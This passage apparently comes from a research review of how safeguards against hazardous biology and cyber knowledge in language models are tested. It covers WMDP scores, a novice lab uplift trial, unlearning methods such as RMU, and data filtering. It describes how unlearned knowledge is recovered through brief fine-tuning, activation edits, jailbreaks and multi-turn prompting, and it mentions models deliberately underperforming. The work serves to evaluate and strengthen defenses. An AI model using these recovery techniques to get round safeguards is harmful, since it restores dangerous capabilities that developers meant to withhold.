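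O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker could also read the paper without the model, so the model may not add much. This is a good reply when the paper states the answer, but it is less convincing when the attacker needs someone to combine twenty papers or explain why an experiment failed, because a model may be able to do that with facts it has just read.

A safeguard could also damage a model's planning or troubleshooting while leaving its factual knowledge intact. The WMDP score would then barely fall, even though the model had become much less useful to an attacker. A small drop in score therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard has failed.

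Some critics object that knowledge isn't what holds attackers back, because equipment and materials are harder to get. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around these obstacles. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they don't establish how far a given drop in the score would set an attacker back.

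### More realistic tests

Open-ended questions are closer to real use, because the model has to write a protocol or an explanation rather than recognize one. They also reveal refusals, which multiple-choice questions often miss. But the answers are hard to grade. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite a Google evaluation in which experts judged answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They warn that such graders have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and that biosecurity experts disagree about how much risk AI adds. Graders may also rate a fluent answer as useful even though it would fail in the laboratory.

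Expert troubleshooting tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, are harder. An expert baseline helps in testing safeguards because it shows how the model's remaining ability compares with that of human experts. If a safeguard cut GPT-6.2 Astra's score on that test from about 61% to 30%, the score would fall by about half but still be higher than the experts' 21.6%. A developer who reported only the size of the drop would make the safeguard seem more effective than it was.

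In agent tests, a model uses software tools to complete a longer task. Examples include ABC-Bench and BioSecBench-Surveillance in biology, and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network in cybersecurity. That network took five months to build, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so repeating the test with the safeguards on is relatively cheap.

Agent tests are stronger evidence in cybersecurity than in biology. A cyberattack consists largely of actions on computers, so breaking into a realistic test network is close to the actual harm. A biology agent produces a design, an analysis or a set of instructions, which someone still has to carry out in a laboratory. If a safeguard makes a biology agent fail, testers have to judge separately how much the failure would hinder the person doing the laboratory work.

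| Kind of test | Main cost | What it can show about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Writing and checking the questions; repeat runs are cheap | Whether the model can still produce the facts |
| Open-ended questions | Grading long answers | Whether the model refuses, and whether its answers look usable |
| Expert troubleshooting | Specialists to write the questions and set a human baseline | Whether the model can still help with practical problems |
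| Agent tasks | Building a realistic environment | Whether the model can still complete a whole task on a computer |
| Trials with people | Recruiting and supervising participants, sometimes for months | Whether the safeguard changes what people achieve |

After each change to a safeguard, a developer can rerun thousands of cheap multiple-choice questions to check whether the model has suddenly regained dangerous knowledge. Repeating an expensive laboratory trial that often would be impossible, so a sensible program would run such trials rarely.

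### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had, and only a trial with people measures it directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest public randomized trial of this kind in dual-use synthetic biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

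They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training and some training in using language models, but no scientific protocols or human help.

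The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a type of adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to deliver genes. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assessors judged success without knowing who had used the models.

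Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The first rate was 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main outcome, but the result is compatible with models more than doubling the chance of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks. When they combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight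 than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

The models scored well on benchmarks but didn't make novices competent at laboratory work. They gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. It is hard to say how much of the problem was due to the models' limited ability and how much to the novices' inability to ask the right questions or spot a bad answer.

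The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, so it measures roughly what novices could do without those filters and doesn't test safeguards. It also can't establish what novices could do with the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

### Could a trial measure a safeguard?

A trial of a safeguard would need at least three groups: people with ordinary resources, people with those resources plus the pre-mitigation model, and people with those resources plus the post-mitigation model. The difference between the last two groups' results would be the safeguard's effect. But if the pre-mitigation model produces no measurable uplift, as on the main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial, the safeguard has no measurable uplift to remove, so finding no difference between the groups would not be evidence that it works.

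Such a trial would also need many people if few of them succeed. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would need about 590 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Counting the steps each person completes would help, because it shows how far people got even if they didn't finish.

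Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard way to report such trials. They want researchers to compare people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

uplift ratio = performance of people with the model / performance of people alone

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds alone but someone succeeds with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. That rule seems too sensitive for small trials, because one participant's lucky success could make the ratio infinite. Researchers should at least report the success rates alongside the ratio.

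Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect, for example a fivefold uplift. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main outcome has an upper limit of 2.62, so their trial rules out a fivefold uplift for novices working under those conditions. It doesn't rule out a doubling, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much damage each success could do.

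Earlier trials had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, most of which involved written plans or answers rather than laboratory work. In Anthropic's tests, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without it on drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, and the difference was statistically significant. The equivalent ratio was 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people doing research tasks related to biological threats and 0.94 in another study of 15 teams planning attacks, but neither result was significant. Four of the nine entries don't include a sample size, and the tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the models fairly.

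Together, these studies and the laboratory trial suggest that a model can improve a written plan more than it improves the laboratory work. But the models, participants and scoring all differed, so this is only a plausible reading. A proper test would give the same people both a planning task and a laboratory task.

Researchers can't ask participants to make a real weapon, so they have to use safe tasks, which raises the problem of proxies again. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task by features such as its complexity, the expertise it requires and the equipment involved, and then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. This would be better than relying on intuition, but their suggested standards are so low that a proxy could meet them and still leave most of the variation in results unexplained. In one place they ask for a proxy to explain more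 than 25% of the variation, and in another they accept a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%.

They also propose using benchmark scores to forecast uplift, so that developers don't have to run a new trial for every model. Researchers would fit an equation to past trials and put the new model's scores into it. This could work for ordinary new models once there are enough good trials, but it could fail badly for a safeguarded model. The equation would rely on benchmark scores and practical abilities rising together, as they do in ordinary models, and a safeguard might lower the scores without lowering the abilities. Researchers would need trials that include safeguarded models before using such a forecast to judge safeguards.

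## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

After unlearning, a model may fail a benchmark because the hazardous knowledge is gone, or because it is still in the weights but the questions no longer bring it out. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can train them further.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, distinguishes three depths of unlearning. In behavioral suppression, the model merely stops answering when asked in the usual way. In representation-level attenuation, the knowledge is also weaker inside the model. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material. The survey treats true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defense for hazardous knowledge and concludes that none of the methods it reviews achieves it. That standard is probably too strict for a hosted service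 whose users can't access the weights, but it is about right for open-weight models.

### How RMU works

Much of the evidence concerns RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer works from. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads hazardous text and its normal activations when it reads anything else:

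1. Pick one layer, fairly early in the stack, and a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers as long as the layer's activations. The direction stays fixed from then on.
2. Run hazardous text through the model. For each token, measure how far the layer's activations are from c·u, where c sets how large the activations should become.
3. Run ordinary text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original. For each token, measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
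4. Adjust the weights to shrink both distances, and repeat.

In symbols, with h for the activations at the chosen layer:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the hazardous tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_original‖² over the ordinary tokens

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the model's activations on every hazardous token toward the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Raising α, the weight on the retain loss, preserves more ordinary knowledge but weakens the forgetting.

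Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

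The residual capability in biology was between 11% and 18%, and the models lost at most two points of general knowledge. This is an excellent result by the standards of the before-and-after experiment. The losses were concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in virology and computer security. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had collected safe biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the hazardous subjects tended to reteach the model the unlearned material.

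Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models still held hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got an answer out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The jailbreak test used just one question from each subject, so it is weak evidence. Li and colleagues were unsure themselves, writing that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it."

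### Gradient ascent and preference-based methods

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite with the texts the model should forget. Used alone, it soon wrecks the model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on texts they want to keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path, rather than back through the steps by which the model learned, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts the training that teaches models which of two answers people prefer. It treats the hazardous text as the rejected answer and is gentler than gradient ascent, so the model is less likely to collapse into gibberish. A simplified version, simNPO, omits NPO's comparison with the original model.

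### Benchmarks that reward hiding

Researchers mostly judge these methods by their scores on a forget set and a retain set. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this kind of evaluation. WMDP and TOFU (which has questions about invented authors) accounted for 31% of the papers. Some papers tested on WMDP alone, although its creators had warned that doing so could give a false sense of safety.

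Thaker and colleagues argue that a method can do well on such a test if the model can tell forget questions from retain questions, because it then only has to fail on the first kind and behave normally on the second. RMU's two-part loss comes close to training for this. Real requests are harder to sort, because a user may ask about a vaccine and a dangerous property of the virus in one sentence. Thaker and colleagues made small changes that linked forget and retain questions, even loosely, using ordinary plain English and no jailbreak attempts. Some models then gave out information they had supposedly forgotten, and others lost safe knowledge that the original benchmark had shown as intact.

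Another objection is that most benchmarks have no hidden questions. If a developer keeps adjusting a method until it does well on the public questions, the method may work on few others.

### The relearning test

To test for removal, one first has to say what it would be. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a neat definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model that learned this in training. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the two models should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Mathematically, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ), which is the amount that either reveals about the other, is zero:

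I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can train a model in both worlds, so they use a relearning test instead. This is further training of a safeguarded model to see how much of the lost capability returns. Their version works like this:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a large training group and a small held-out group.
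4. Train the unlearned model on the training group.
5. Test it on the held-out group.

The training neither states the held-out facts nor provides any way to infer them. If the model is taught the year of one event and then starts to get the years of other events right, those years must already have been stored in the model. The extra training has undone a tendency to answer badly on the subject. If the facts had been removed, the held-out score would stay near chance.

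Older relearning tests counted how many training steps a model needed to recover an unlearned capability. Those results are hard to interpret because no one knows how quick a recovery must be to show that the capability was only hidden, and because the training itself may teach the model the answers. Keeping the facts used for retraining independent of the facts used for testing avoids the second problem and lets the tester train on many more examples.

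Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and tested a form of gradient ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU. For each set of facts, they trained on 628 and held out 157. One set covered the years of twentieth-century events, another came from MMLU, and a third came from WMDP, with questions removed if they overlapped or tested a skill rather than a fact. They applied unlearning to the facts as plain text and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing one format.

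When unlearning lowered retain-set accuracy by no more than 5%, further training recovered at least 88% of the held-out accuracy for every method. This percentage is the unlearned model's score after further training divided by the original model's score after the same training. It somewhat overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a model that knew nothing would count as 42% recovered, and a recovery of 88% would mean that about 79% of the above-chance score had returned. By either measure, unlearning had left most of the knowledge in the model.

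Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on made-up birthdays, which they had taught the model in a short round of extra training. Unlearning was much more robust on these. They warn that tests on facts learned this way can overestimate a method's robustness. This is a reason to doubt the good results some methods achieve on TOFU, which also relies on invented facts and extra training.

### How little training it takes

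Restoring a capability that RMU has suppressed seems to take very little data, computation or money. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that training on 10 unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. This agrees with the earlier result that five retain-set samples reversed nearly all of RMU's effect. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so this is nearly as strong evidence of hiding as Deeb and Roger's test.

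Łucki and colleagues also restored most of the capability without any training, by removing certain directions from the model's activations. Jailbreaks that earlier researchers had reported as useless against unlearning worked when Łucki and colleagues applied them more carefully. They conclude that, from an attacker's point of view, unlearning may not be fundamentally different from refusal training. The evidence supports this conclusion for the methods of 2024, at least when the attacker has the model's weights.

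### Is removal easier to verify than refusal?

Deeb and Roger's test helps anyone deciding whether to believe a developer's claim that a capability has been removed. Testers can't try every jailbreak, so it's hard to verify that a model will always refuse, but they can check a claim of removal with one strong attack. If training the model's weights on hundreds of the forgotten facts doesn't bring back the rest, a cleverly worded prompt probably won't either. The test should also catch most models that underperform on purpose, since the training rewards right answers.

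The argument holds only if the further training is done well. A developer could make a model hard to fine-tune without removing the knowledge, and a careless tester would then report that the knowledge was gone. Testers therefore need to try a range of training settings and report the highest recovery they get, as Deeb and Roger did with one of their settings.

The test might also be too harsh. Perhaps unlearning removes the facts but leaves enough related knowledge for the model to rebuild them quickly. This is plausible for a subject such as virology, where one fact supports another, but hard to believe for the exact year of an event, because related knowledge wouldn't tell the model whether it happened in 1948 or 1949. Even if the facts were removed, an attacker who can rebuild them with little effort still gets the capability.

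The bigger limitation is that the test only works for facts that are independent of each other. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is a skill, and practice on some problems would normally help with others, so a rise in the score on held-out problems wouldn't prove that the skill had survived unlearning.

### What an attacker can get with prompts

Users of a hosted service who can't fine-tune the model might still be able to bring the knowledge back with the right prompt. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tests this with WMDP++, which adds three kinds of jailbreak to WMDP's direct questions, along with a set of boundary questions to measure the damage to safe expert knowledge.

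They tested RMU, NPO, simNPO and two other methods. ELM trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that would disturb retained knowledge. The table shows the biology results for Llama-3-8B, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Direct hazardous questions | Strongest of three jailbreaks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Boundary questions |
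|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 38% |

The unlearning methods RMU and simNPO look equally good on direct questions. Under the strongest jailbreak, simNPO's residual capability rises from about 2% to 80%, while RMU's rises only to 7%. A developer who chose between them on the usual WMDP score would miss this difference.

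The jailbreak responsible for most of this recovery needs access to the weights. Two others need only a conversation with the model, and they recovered nothing from simNPO or OrthoGrad on Llama. Users of a hosted service would therefore have recovered much less than the table suggests. But withholding the weights doesn't reliably prevent recovery. On Zephyr-7B, conversation alone raised ELM's score from 27% to 54%.

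The "worst-case" score is also flawed because it is the highest result from the three jailbreaks and leaves out the direct questions, so it can be lower than what a user gets by simply asking. This happened twice, both times with simNPO on Zephyr. The model scored 46% on direct questions against a "worst case" of 41% in biology, and 34.0% against 33.5% in cybersecurity. The score also leaves out a separate experiment in which Diamant and colleagues put example questions with answers before each hazardous question. Ordinary biology exam questions raised ELM's score on Zephyr to 56%, higher than any of the jailbreaks did. A real worst case would be the highest score under any condition tested. These omissions don't change the ranking on Llama, where the gaps are large.

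Even a normal conversation can restore some of the accuracy that unlearning removed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models to reconsider their answers to WMDP's biology questions, without saying whether the answers were right. For a Llama model unlearned with NPO, accuracy rose from 25% to 48%. That gain is more than half of the original model's above-chance score when it was also asked to reconsider. With gradient ascent, accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, and with RMU it stayed at 27%. Zephyr models recovered far less, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

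When a model answered wrong, Pan and Wang also told it so, removed that answer from the options, and let it try again. Random guessing would score 50% on this test rather than 25%, because a guesser picks from four options and, if wrong, from the remaining three. On Llama, the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 76% and the one unlearned with NPO scored 70%. The RMU model scored 54%, barely more than guessing.

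They suspect that RMU makes models stick to their answers rather than removing their knowledge. When they told the RMU version of Llama that an answer was wrong but left all four options available, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for the NPO version. This rigidity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model still did little better than chance when it had to pick a different answer, so these prompts didn't recover any knowledge that remained.

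### Damage to neighboring knowledge

A model that can't answer anything will pass every extraction test. This is a serious problem for the RMU result on Llama, where general knowledge fell from 60% to 40% and the boundary score fell from 100% to 26%, which is what guessing would produce. The cybersecurity version also resisted every jailbreak, but its MMLU score was 23%. It had lost all measurable general knowledge, so its resistance is not evidence that it forgot selectively.

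Some of the identical scores support the same conclusion. When example questions came first, the Llama models unlearned with RMU and simNPO both scored exactly 24.67% on the hazardous biology questions, and most methods scored exactly 25% on the boundary questions. Different methods would rarely produce the same score if the models' answers depended on the questions. The models more likely gave the same letter every time, which counting the answer letters would confirm.

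Zephyr is a fairer test of RMU, because Diamant and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released rather than tuning the method themselves. Zephyr's general knowledge score fell by only one point. Its hazardous knowledge score fell from 66% before unlearning to 32% on direct questions and 36% under the strongest jailbreak. This is good evidence that RMU can resist prompts without badly damaging the model. The extreme damage on Llama may come from how RMU was tuned, since Deeb and Roger applied it to a Llama model of the same size with much less damage.

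Even on Zephyr, the boundary score fell from 98% to 47%, while the same model lost only three points on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. A developer who checked only MMLU, or even only its biology questions, would think the safeguard had barely harmed the model, but a working microbiologist would find the model badly damaged.

These boundary scores are based on questions written by GPT-5.2, 100 for each subject, with four on each of 25 topics. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, checked the biology ones. Diamant and colleagues make the reasonable but unproven inference that the method should work in biology because it passed inspection in cybersecurity.

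Llama-3-8B's perfect score is also suspicious, because the questions were meant to be PhD-level and the same model scored only 69% on WMDP. The boundary questions are probably much easier than the hazardous ones, or their answer options make the right answer too easy to guess. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ±10 points. The fall from 98% to 47% is far larger than that, but the two-point difference between NPO and OrthoGrad could be chance.

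Unlearning can hide boundary knowledge as well as remove it. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr scored 28% on the biology boundary questions, but 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. The safe knowledge had survived almost completely, but ordinary users would rarely have been able to use it. Testers should therefore try as hard to draw out safe knowledge as hazardous knowledge, and report the boundary score with and without that help.

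### Why the findings on RMU seem to conflict

Diamant and colleagues rate RMU the most robust of the five methods, while Łucki and colleagues undid it by training the model further on 10 examples. Both findings can be right because they tested different attacks, and WMDP++ does not include further training.

The way RMU works probably explains this. Every prompt has to pass through the layers that RMU altered, which scramble anything they detect as hazardous. Further training can repair those layers, making the knowledge stored in the rest of the network usable again. This would also explain why a few unrelated examples are enough, since the training only has to correct one learned distortion, not teach the model biology.

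RMU doesn't fully resist prompts either. Łucki and colleagues got careful jailbreaks to work, and Deeb and Roger cite handwritten attacks that succeeded where many automated ones had failed.

On a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, RMU is therefore a useful extra obstacle to misuse. If the developer sells fine-tuning, Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning after the customer's training and just before the model goes into service. That could work, but the developer would have to repeat the unlearning and the tests for each customized model. Li and colleagues did not try to address relearning in open-weight models, and RMU gives those models almost no protection against anyone willing to do a little training.

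### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use it to remove what unlearning leaves behind. One of their experiments shows why such a step is needed. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for the dangerous capability, and a second model of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

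By any ordinary benchmark, the bilingual model now looked as if it had never learned Korean. Yet when both models were trained on Korean text, it picked up the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers but differ greatly in how much hidden capability they retain. Comparing scores before and after unlearning can't distinguish them, even with a perfect reference model.

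Developers rarely have such a reference model, so Lee and colleagues apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then use it as the teacher for a student that starts from random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so capabilities that the teacher retains but doesn't show in those outputs mostly don't transfer. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

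Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × scaled random noise

The mixing value m runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which erases it. Distillation then continues until the model regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the training data once. Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

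Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks: the two languages and a similar experiment with arithmetic. The WMDP results are less impressive. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues blame this on too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. They may be right, but confirming it would require a much larger budget.

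For a leading model, 60–80% of the cost of retraining is still very expensive. The idea is more practical where developers already distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because unlearning first adds little to the cost. The large model would still have any capability that unlearning had only hidden, so its weights would still need protection.

Newer work also tries to avoid damaging neighboring knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) pairs hazardous requests with safe ones on closely related subjects. The method records the model's activations on the safe requests, finds the directions that account for 95% of their variation, and blocks any weight change that would act along those directions. In the edited layers, these directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves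 most dimensions available for unlearning.

On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still handled all the matched safe requests correctly. On Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second variant, which edits the weights in a single step without training, lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 31.5% on one model and from 41.1% to 39.1% on another. By the residual-capability formula, the first model kept about half of its above-chance score and the second kept nearly nine-tenths.

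Ronchetti also ran a relearning test. A model trained with a standard version of the method, without the blocked directions, regained half of what it had unlearned within 30 steps, while both of his variants resisted relearning for all 100 steps of the test. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single-author paper on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and 100 steps is a short test. Lee and colleagues trained for 500 steps on their language and arithmetic tasks, and an attacker with a downloaded model could keep training for as long as their computing budget allowed.

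## Does it work to keep hazardous information out of the training data?

RMU fails against further training because the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing hazardous documents before training begins. Someone who downloads the model then has to teach it the subject, which should take more data and computing than recovering knowledge that is still in the weights. Most tests so far support this, but they also show that teaching the model can take very few resources.

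### How a filter works

A modern training set holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues put a cheap screen in front of a more expensive one:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 biology papers, the forget corpus that Li and colleagues supply with WMDP.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training set, and about 92% pass at this point.
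3. A classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous material. It learned to do this from 198,184 labeled documents.
4. The program removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

Setting the classifier's threshold low removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that this classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision).

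O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. For the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final phase, when a model trains on more specialized, higher-quality text, and it cut the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. Their results are therefore mostly evidence about filtering by keyword alone.

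The keywords also came from the same collection of papers that the WMDP question writers used, so the filter probably covers the benchmark's topics better than it would cover a danger for which nobody has assembled such a collection.

Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

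### Training the same model with and without the material

O'Brien and colleagues measured what filtering takes away from a model by training several models with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents in the filtered sets to replace the text that had been removed.

The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, to save computing for the filtering experiments. On the fill-in version of the questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version that leaves out guessable questions. But circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, lowered the multiple-choice score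 further.

General knowledge and common-sense scores hardly changed. But the retain set left out virology because it overlaps with the hazardous questions, so these scores are weak evidence about safe knowledge closely related to the hazardous material, where unlearning did the most damage.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information by training them on WMDP's biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted throughout. The researchers found no published attack on a language model of at least a billion parameters that had used as many steps or as many different examples.

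They also ran the same attack with Wikipedia text, which contained no special biology material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions stayed the same. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models, because unrelated training can't supply facts that they never learned.

One attack did better than expected. O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations directly, which raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in ones. They suspect the altered models had become better at guessing from the answer options.

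Filtering is much weaker when the attacker supplies the facts, as the open-book results showed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using an abstract in the prompt, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of the safeguards stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and put an abstract in the prompt.

This weakness could be useful for a hosted service. A developer could train the model on filtered data, keep the withheld information in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts.

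In addition to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. A model can't learn correct biology from incorrect papers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Small gains on such a benchmark after further training may therefore not reflect real knowledge.

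### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards their harmless parts too, and may still miss hazardous passages in documents that are mostly harmless. Models can learn from these short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A classifier labels each token in context, since a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. The developer can then either keep the flagged tokens in the text but not train the model to predict them (loss masking), or replace them with a placeholder (removal).

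Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents.

They express the effect as a slowdown:

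slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The 7,000 figure is less precise than it looks because it seems to require extrapolating beyond the trained models. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest unfiltered model used roughly 1/900 as much computing as the largest.

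The effect was also large on other tests. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria."

Document filtering looks weaker in the relearning results. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 13 times for token removal. O'Brien and colleagues had found a gap of more than ten times between document filtering and the safeguards they compared it with.

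Filtering might also make a model harder to control, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognize a request it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal learned this well, and refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, which would matter to a developer who wanted to allow some parts of a filtered subject and block the rest.

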